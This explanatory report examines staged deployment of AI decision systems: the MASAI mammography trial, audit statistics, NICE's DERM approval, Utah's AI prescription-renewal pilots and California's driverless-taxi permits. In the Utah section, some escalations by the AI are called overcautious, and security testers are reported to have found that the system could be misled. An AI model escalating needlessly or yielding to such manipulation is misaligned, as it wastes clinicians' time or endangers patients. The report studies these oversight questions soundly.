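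There is strong evidence that a screening service can safely use AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each scan. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of scans, and radiologists were to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

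| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. The false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings after a scan that seemed normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement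 if the interval's upper limit was below 1.20, so it passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference was 11 cases and could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent when interval cancers were counted as misses, which is encouraging. But screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would probably have become dangerous later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would have done the women no good. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early tumour, so harmless cancers are less likely to explain most of the difference.

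The MASAI trial supports a modest kind of conditional deployment. The software alone decided whether a scan got a second reader, but a radiologist still read every scan. The radiologists could see the risk scores and, after finishing their own reading, turn on marks showing suspicious areas. This advice may have contributed as much to the extra cancers detected as the way the software divided the work. The trial therefore does not show that a hospital could safely leave low-scoring scans unread.

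The trial also had a good fallback for when the system was unavailable. When the software failed to process 342 scans, radiologists gave them the standard reading. This was easy because half of the trial was still using double reading. A service that had cut its staff to match the new workload would find it harder.

### Checking decisions after they take effect

A review condition protects against faults that appear after launch. The hypothetical system decides 2,500 claims a month, and the panel re-decides a random 125 of them. If the panel finds seven or more errors, the system stops deciding claims.

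When the true error rate is p, the number of errors in the audit sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 125p, so the chance of an alarm is about 1 minus the sum of e^(−λ)·λᵏ/k! for k from 0 to 6. The exact chance is very slightly lower.

| True error rate | Errors expected in the sample | Chance of an alarm each month | Extra mistakes each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0 |
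| 4% | 5 | 24% | 50 |
| 20% | 25 | Almost 100% | 450 |

At the normal error rate, a false alarm would occur about once in six years. A breakdown that made a fifth of the decisions wrong would almost certainly trigger the alarm at the first audit. But if the error rate only doubled, the alarm would take about four months on average to go off, and the system would make some 200 extra mistakes in that time. In one case in five, the alarm would still not have gone off after six months.

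The agency could audit 500 claims a month and set the alarm at 18 errors. False alarms would be just as rare, and the monthly chance of detecting a doubled error rate would rise from 24 to 70 per cent. Because two assessors read each claim, the panel would have to do 1,000 readings a month instead of 250. The agency could also improve detection without adding readings by combining the results over three months. An alarm at 13 errors in 375 claims would detect a doubling in 73 per cent of quarters, compared with 56 per cent for three separate monthly checks with about the same risk of a false alarm. The agency should keep a monthly alarm as well, since it can't wait three months to discover a complete breakdown.

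Using a single assessor to save money would make the alarm useless. An assessor who errs on 3 per cent of claims would disagree with about 4.9 per cent of the system's decisions even if the system was wrong on only 2 per cent. The alarm would go off in about two months out of five, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

Random audits are also bad at finding faults that affect few people. If the system started refusing everyone with a rare illness, and their claims were one in a hundred, the sample would include about one of them a month. The agency needs extra samples from the groups it is most worried about, and it should check complaints and appeals for patterns.

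The protocol should set out what happens after an alarm. Staff take over the 2,500 monthly claims, which is possible only if the agency has kept enough staff, and the panel examines the errors for a common cause. The agency also has to reopen the affected claims that the system has already decided. Review after the event shortens a failure but doesn't prevent it, so it is poor protection where the first mistake cannot be undone.

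Some adopters would have to pay for the data they need to audit a system. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that autonomous eye-screening systems gain speed and access by giving up continual feedback from clinicians. A practice that sends a patient home with a negative result will not learn of a mistake until someone examines the eye again. To find out how often these results are wrong, it would have to send a random sample of them to a specialist.

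### Approval with an end date

A time limit stops a provisional approval from becoming permanent by default. Utah has also used temporary permission for its prescription-renewal pilots, but a larger example is DERM in England. Made by Skin Analytics, DERM analyses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions after a family doctor has referred the patient for suspected cancer. If DERM classes the lesion as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the image. If it flags possible cancer or a precancerous condition, a dermatologist reviews the case.

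In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, recommended DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. The case for acting early was the long wait for a diagnosis. In 2023/24, 120,000 people on the urgent pathway waited more than 28 days to learn whether they had cancer, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Only about 6 per cent of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so dermatologists spend much of their time on people who could safely wait.

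NICE's committee had first recommended more research, and the evidence was mixed. In the company's NHS data, DERM caught 97 per cent of cancers, but only 27,747 of the 85,955 lesions had been assessed by a recent version of the software and had a known outcome. One study found that DERM caught 94 per cent, against 97 per cent for dermatologists reading images remotely. The confidence intervals overlapped, and nobody had tested whether the two were equivalent.

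Skin Analytics (2026) claims that DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5 per cent of the time. This sounds better than it is, because 94 per cent of the people referred don't have cancer, so discharging people at random would be right 94 per cent of the time. Suppose 10,000 people are referred and 600 have cancer. If DERM catches 97 per cent of cancers and clears 42 per cent of the other lesions, the rate assumed in the company's economic model, it discharges about 3,950 people without cancer and 18 with it. That is roughly one missed cancer in every 220 discharges, which matches the 99.5 per cent. If it catches only 94 per cent of cancers, the number missed doubles to 36, but the 99.5 per cent figure falls only to 99.1 per cent.

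NICE combined the time limit with restrictions on which cases are eligible and with human review. DERM cannot assess lesions on the palms or soles, under the nails or hidden by hair, and about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. A health professional must also review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. DERM missed no cancers in this group in the company's data, but the numbers were small. NHS England advises hospitals to begin with a second reading of every case and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". It does not define this confidence, so each hospital has to set its own criteria for the move or rely on impression.

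The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS* reports that the British Association of Dermatologists recommended a stricter rule, under which a dermatologist would have some input for every patient until there is more evidence. According to NICE's figures, a human review could raise the share of cancers caught from 95 to about 98 per cent, but reviewers at two NHS trusts (hospital organisations) overturned 40 to 50 per cent of the cases that DERM had marked for discharge. Overturning that many would use up much of the time that DERM is supposed to save. The choice depends on whether dermatologists would find more cancers among the patients DERM would discharge or among the people still waiting.

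Newer evidence suggests that the time saving is real. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on 8,391 patients at two hospital sites that used an autonomous skin-cancer system. After exclusions, the system discharged 31 per cent of patients at one site and 25 per cent at the other, and the researchers estimated a 62 per cent gain in clinical capacity compared with face-to-face appointments. They found few missed cancers and no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up. These are conference results, and slow-growing cancers can take a long time to be detected.

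A time limit works only if someone is willing to enforce it. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) provides for yearly checks and allows NICE to withdraw the guidance if the data are late or unlikely to answer the questions. It also allows an extension and does not end the recommendation automatically. The invented agency should instead require the system to stop on the end date unless a named official has read the evidence and renewed the approval.

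The required evidence can also change. The May 2025 guidance called for more data on DERM's accuracy compared with remote dermatologists. The evidence plan, as it stood in 2026, treats this comparison as useful but not essential, and describes the existing evidence as good but indirect. The essential items are DERM's effect on services and its accuracy for people with black or brown skin. There may be good reasons for the change, but an adopter that revises its evidence requirements during a trial should publish its reasons.

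Meanwhile, more hospitals are adopting DERM. NICE kept its recommendation in place when it reviewed the guidance in March 2026. In October 2026, Skin Analytics announced that all 18 NHS trusts in the South East would start using the system that autumn, in a three-year rollout. It was already in use at 25 trusts. NICE's evidence period, counted from publication, ends in May 2028, more than a year before the rollout does. NICE had warned buyers to consider that its recommendation might end when they negotiated contracts. Once hospitals have rearranged their clinics around DERM, withdrawing it will be much harder, even if the evidence is disappointing.

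Wider use could also produce better evidence, if someone collects it properly. The University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM* describes a study of up to 16 trusts, about half of which use DERM. Its researchers will compare existing services, so they will have to separate DERM's effect from other differences between hospitals and check for software changes. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on the company's paper *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, note that the company modified DERM's algorithm partway through the period covered by an earlier set of NHS data. An approval should therefore lapse when the software changes substantially, as well as on its end date.

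### When conditional deployment is justified

Conditional deployment makes sense when, in a trial on the adopter's own cases, the system has made fewer mistakes than the present process on the kinds of cases it will decide. It best suits cases where a wrong decision does limited harm or where someone will correct it soon. The adopter also needs a reliable way to find out which decisions were wrong, and enough trained staff to take the cases back. A bail court would struggle with this pathway because it never learns how the people it detained would have behaved if released. A benefits agency in the EU would probably need a law authorising automated decisions.

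The invented agency meets the first requirement for claims the system is confident about, and its panel can audit them. Its main weakness is wrong refusals, which leave people without income for months. If the law allows it, the agency could begin by letting the system grant claims it is confident about and send every possible refusal to a caseworker. This would prevent about 300 fewer mistakes a year, half of the expected reduction. The agency could later let the system refuse claims too, if audits showed that its proposed refusals were at least as reliable as those of staff.

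## A staged adoption in practice: Utah's prescription-renewal pilots

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one first. Its first pilot uses a system from the telehealth company Doctronic and is designed to move from advisory mode to conditional deployment in three phases. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the system sends renewals itself and doctors check all of them afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a sample.

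Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Since 2024, its AI policy office has been able to offer companies "regulatory mitigation", in which the agency responsible for a rule promises not to enforce it against one company for one described use and a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) with Doctronic in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. The following January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country in which AI could legally take part in renewal decisions.

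### What the system may do

The system may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, including blood-pressure pills, asthma inhalers, antidepressants and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder are also excluded.

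A patient first proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for a more recent version of the prescription. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal.

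Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The system must escalate a case if the records conflict, if the patient may be having complications from the drug, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The agreement does not define those thresholds, so a reader cannot tell how cautious the last rule is.

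The drug list is also less cautious than the state has suggested. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, says that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also proposes requiring Doctronic to have current laboratory results before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots, and requiring a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four drugs were on the list. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The office has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine.

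### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions per group

| Phase in the signed agreement | Cases | Physician review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
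| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review described a first gate in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, but the signed agreement counts 250 patients across all drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office changed the rule. Each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The office does not date the change, but the January report suggests that someone was already describing the gate this way at launch.

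The new rule is much safer for the less common drugs. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 requests would involve one of those five. A system that made no errors in seven such cases could still have a true error rate of about 35 per cent on them. After 250 such cases without an error, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1.2 per cent. If the new groups match the nine classes on the list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of about 250.

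Neither version sets a pass mark. The office says in its FAQ that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate, and that missing a benchmark stops it from advancing. But Doctronic's agreement names its benchmarks without giving any numbers. The office therefore sets its standard after seeing the results, though this lets officials consider how serious each disagreement was.

A system can also pass a gate too quickly if the gate depends only on the number of cases. The hypothetical benefits agency receives 250 claims in just over a day, so it would need to set a minimum period as well.

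### The first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent, for example when the patient needed new laboratory work. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

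| Per 1,000 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65: more information needed |
| System escalated (280) | 193 | 87: escalation unnecessary |

The 65 cases are the main concern for phase two, when prescriptions like these would go to the pharmacy before a physician saw them. The 87 unnecessary escalations take up physicians' time but are unlikely to hurt anyone, and the state says it welcomes overcaution in a new system.

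Wanting another test is a milder objection than thinking that a patient should stop taking the drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's own analyses rated the reported disagreements as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, but the real risk of a missing test depends on what it would have shown. About three months after launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

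The missing results also point to a weakness in the system's design. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug last month, but not that her kidneys have since got worse. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly treats. It still advised against requiring access to health records, because this might have made renewals harder to get for patients without a regular doctor, about 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate. Doctronic would instead encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and note why any of them declined.

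The memorandum argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on a pharmacy's own records, and covering doctors often work through queues of requests with little individual review. The comparison is fair, but the memorandum concedes that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. Without a baseline error rate for ordinary renewals, the state cannot tell whether the AI is better or worse.

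The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. If so, a score of 91 per cent may be about as high as any careful prescriber could get. But agreement does not show that a decision was right, and Doctronic's reviewers judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might never learn of it. The state could check for such omissions by having a clinician interview a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes.

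Before the pilot, Doctronic had cited a study of 500 urgent-care appointments in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases, although its first diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines. Physicians in the pilot questioned nine in every 100 recommended renewals, whereas anyone relying on the 99.2 per cent figure would have expected fewer than one. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, a March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found meaningful guardrails in the pilot but limited evidence from before deployment.

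### What numerical gates would catch

Utah's second pilot uses Legion Health's system, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. The system must refer a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. This pilot does have pass marks. According to talking points from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and then on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's 91 per cent is well below both marks.

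The first gate allows at most 4 disagreements in 250 cases, because 5 would mean exactly 98 per cent agreement, which is not enough to pass. If physicians would disagree with a share p of the system's decisions in the long run, its chance of passing is the sum of C(250, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to 4, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 250. The second gate allows at most 9 disagreements in 1,000 cases.

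| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost 0% |

The second gate is far stricter, but it comes after the system has started sending prescriptions straight to pharmacies. A system with a 3 per cent disagreement rate has about a one in eight chance of reaching that stage. If it did, it would issue about 30 prescriptions that a physician would have questioned, and the second gate would then almost certainly stop it. Legion could avoid most of this by applying the stricter test before the first transition, which would require 750 more advance reviews.

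Even the stricter gate is poor at detecting rare errors. An error that occurs once in 2,000 cases has about a 12 per cent chance of appearing in the first 250, and a 46 per cent chance of appearing in all 1,250. Phase three would do little better. If Doctronic's system issued 2,000 renewals a month, it would make about one such error a month, and a monthly check of 5–10 per cent would include one only every 10 to 20 months on average. The state would have to rely mainly on reports from patients and pharmacists to find such errors. The agreement requires Doctronic to pass on any complaint or harm it learns of, but patients may not realise that a renewal caused their symptoms.

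Legion's agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Renewing a drug for a suicidal patient would count the same as renewing one for a patient whose check-up was slightly overdue. An agreement rate doesn't measure delays either. TechRepublic reports that urgent cases are supposed to reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. If that means eight-hour days, an urgent case could wait three working days.

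### The medical board and other critics

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. It objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and new drug interactions and considers whether the dose is still right. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

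The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The first point answers the call for immediate suspension well, but it applies only to phase one. The state promised that the system would have to show "consistent safety" before moving to the later phases, but again gave no figure. It also invited the board to review the pilot's data, and the board has since set up a working group on AI proposals.

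Other doctors shared the board's concern about missed symptoms. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient renewing a prescription may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician must work out whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's system asks about side effects, so the disagreement is over how well it judges the answers.

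Michelle Mello, a health policy and law professor at Stanford, raised two further problems in *JAMA Health Forum*. As TechTarget reports, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the original system faced.

The agreement supports the second warning. The office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. Doctronic also plans to use clinical outcomes to train the AI, and the agreement does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart after an update. So far, though, the known changes to the first gate and the drug list have made the pilot stricter. The state has also included Mello in its healthcare AI advisory group, so one of its critics is now in a position to object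 to looser terms.

Outside security testers found that someone trying to mislead the system might succeed. The office concluded that typical users were unlikely to be harmed, partly because hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

### Who is shielded and who can still be sued

The agreement protects Doctronic from state licensing enforcement when its AI authorises renewals within the agreed limits. It also protects the physician named on the prescription, but only if that is the physician's sole role. A physician who deals directly with a patient or another health professional is not covered. This exclusion is reasonable, because anyone who treats a patient should meet the usual standards, but it also gives the named physician a reason not to phone a patient about a worrying answer.

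Despite this protection, injured patients can still sue, other state bodies can still act against the company, and federal law still applies. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic's position therefore depends partly on the agency not changing its mind.

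Doctronic's terms of service included clauses meant to remove much of what the agreement had preserved for patients. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the launch price of $4 a renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The state's presentation to the medical board lists clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

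The office's FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI. Doctronic's agreement contained neither rule, although Becker's Hospital Review reported that the company had bought malpractice insurance. Mello's first criticism was therefore fair. The new rules make it more likely that an injured patient can recover money, but they don't settle how a court would divide the blame between the company and a named physician who had never seen the case.

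### The October 2026 pilots

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. The other two give AI a larger role. Expect Fitness will draw up physical therapy plans for women with pelvic floor disorders, and Nolla Health will diagnose mild to moderate acne from photographs and issue first-time prescriptions for creams and gels. Nolla's system may not prescribe oral drugs, and it must block certain patients or escalate their cases, including anyone who is pregnant or under 18.

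Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) sets out the requirements for each phase of Nolla's pilot. In the first phase, two physicians review every prescription before the system sends it. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95 per cent agreement and must not have missed any "hard stop", a case the system must refuse or escalate. In the next phase, physicians review every case after the prescription is sent, and eventually they review only a sample of at least 10 per cent.

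These gates improve on Legion's in two ways. Two independent reviewers can show how often physicians disagree with each other, which helps the state decide whether 95 per cent is a sensible threshold. The rule on hard stops separates dangerous errors from ordinary differences of opinion, but its strength depends on how many hard-stop cases occur. If 15 of 300 patients should trigger a hard stop, a system that caught all 15 could still miss up to 18 per cent of such cases in the long run. The state could get a better estimate by running several hundred made-up patients through the system.

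The state has also strengthened its supervision of the acne and physical therapy pilots. Regulators must be told of any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case in advance. Outside auditors will examine decision logs and test the guardrails, and outside evaluators will vet new pilot proposals of all kinds. Doctronic's agreement relied mainly on monthly reports from the company and did not provide for an automatic return to full review.

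### Where the Doctronic pilot stands

The state last clearly described the pilot's phase in the spring of 2026, when it was still in phase one. Until at least then, the AI was an advisory system, although some reports had said from the start that it was renewing prescriptions without physicians. It is unclear whether any medication group has advanced since.

It is also unclear whether the agreement is still in force. Its 12-month term began when the parties signed it in October 2025, about two months before the service opened, and ended in October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the term ended. In late October 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still listed October 2026 as the end date and said that continuing would require a decision, but it did not say whether it had made one.

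If the pilot ended in phase one, Utah would know how often physicians accept the system's recommendations, but not what happens when the system sends prescriptions on its own. It would also know little about whether patients benefit, because the office had scheduled most of those measurements for the later phases.

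## Replacing the human decision-maker

Even in the last phase of Utah's pilot, physicians would check some renewals and take the cases that the system escalates. Under full replacement, people handle only appeals, audits and failures.

At the invented agency, full replacement would remove the caseworkers who might catch a misread file before the claimant was refused. The agency would also lose the staff who spot patterns, such as repeated refusals caused by a clinic's new report form. Within a year or two, few people there would be ready to handle the 200 claims a day if the system failed.

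Full replacement could give claimants an answer in minutes instead of weeks, and two people with the same evidence should get the same answer, right or wrong. The agency would save most of its caseworkers' wages. It can also prevent errors where human review adds them. At the pilot's error rates, having staff review the system's confident answers adds about 300 mistakes a year.

Staff still make fewer mistakes than the system on the harder claims, so letting it decide every claim would lead to 600 more mistakes a year than conditional deployment. Full replacement would match conditional deployment only if the system's error rate on the harder claims fell from 17 to 14 per cent.

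Two real replacements, California's driverless taxis and an Australian debt-recovery scheme called Robodebt, turned out very differently.

### California's three permits

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put the cars on the road, and from the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a compulsory three-step sequence on 28 April 2026. The company first tests its cars with a safety driver, who can take over and may face prosecution after a crash. After 50,000 miles, it can apply to test with nobody at the wheel, and after another 50,000 miles without a driver, it can apply for a deployment permit. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service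 Programs*, companies in the commission's deployment programmes may charge fares.

The test miles must cover the full range of conditions in which the cars will operate. The company also submits a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The DMV approves the application only if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of injury.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also limits the scope creep that Michelle Mello warned about in Utah. A company that wants to enter a new area, add a vehicle model or raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour must apply again, normally after another 25,000 test miles. But the deployment permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so the cars keep running if officials do nothing.

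The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where it operates. At that rate, a car as dangerous as the average driver would have an 83 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Even a car five times as dangerous would have a 39 per cent chance. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its cars were safer than the average driver.

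Test miles can still expose cars that freeze at junctions or brake for no reason. The approval test sets no maximum crash rate, so the decision about whether the cars are safe enough depends mostly on the safety case and the DMV's judgement. There is little evidence yet about how well the new sequence works. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the earlier rules did not require companies to move through the stages in order, and Waymo got its permit under those rules.

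### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have over the same distance.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
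| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

This works out at about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and about 3 serious crashes instead of 58.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and total mileage for passenger vehicles in each area, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. An estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It doesn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

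The result holds when these choices change. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. San Francisco's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix, so the Bay Area accounts for more than half of the expected crashes but less than a third of the miles. Excluding it would lower the reduction to about 73 per cent.

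Waymo did this analysis itself, using the method from a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The company lists the crashes it counted, so other researchers can check them against federal records.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less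 often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate in Austin, where the sample was small, and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses count different crashes over different years, so both could be right, but the gap is wide enough that a San Francisco official should ask Waymo to explain it.

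The IIHS researchers also had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they kept only 22 per cent of the 736 they reviewed. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but its competitors do not, so nobody can calculate the competitors' crash rates. Waymo's record is not evidence that its competitors' cars are safe. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, which should close this gap within the state.

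Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes two further criticisms. The first is that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with everything else on the road, including old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mainly reflect automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car. It matters less to a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because many of the trips they would replace would be in ordinary cars with ordinary drivers.

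The second criticism comes from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that such summaries can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and traffic jams. Crash rates do leave out some harm, such as when a stalled taxi holds up an ambulance.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. About 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015, and Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, or about one death per 85 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles.

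### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, to expand its driverless taxi service in San Francisco to all hours. According to the California State Assembly, within days Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and been in a collision with a fire engine. The only penalties the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could then impose were suspending or revoking a permit. It instead got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

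On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise had to return to testing with a safety driver and never regained permission to drive without one. General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

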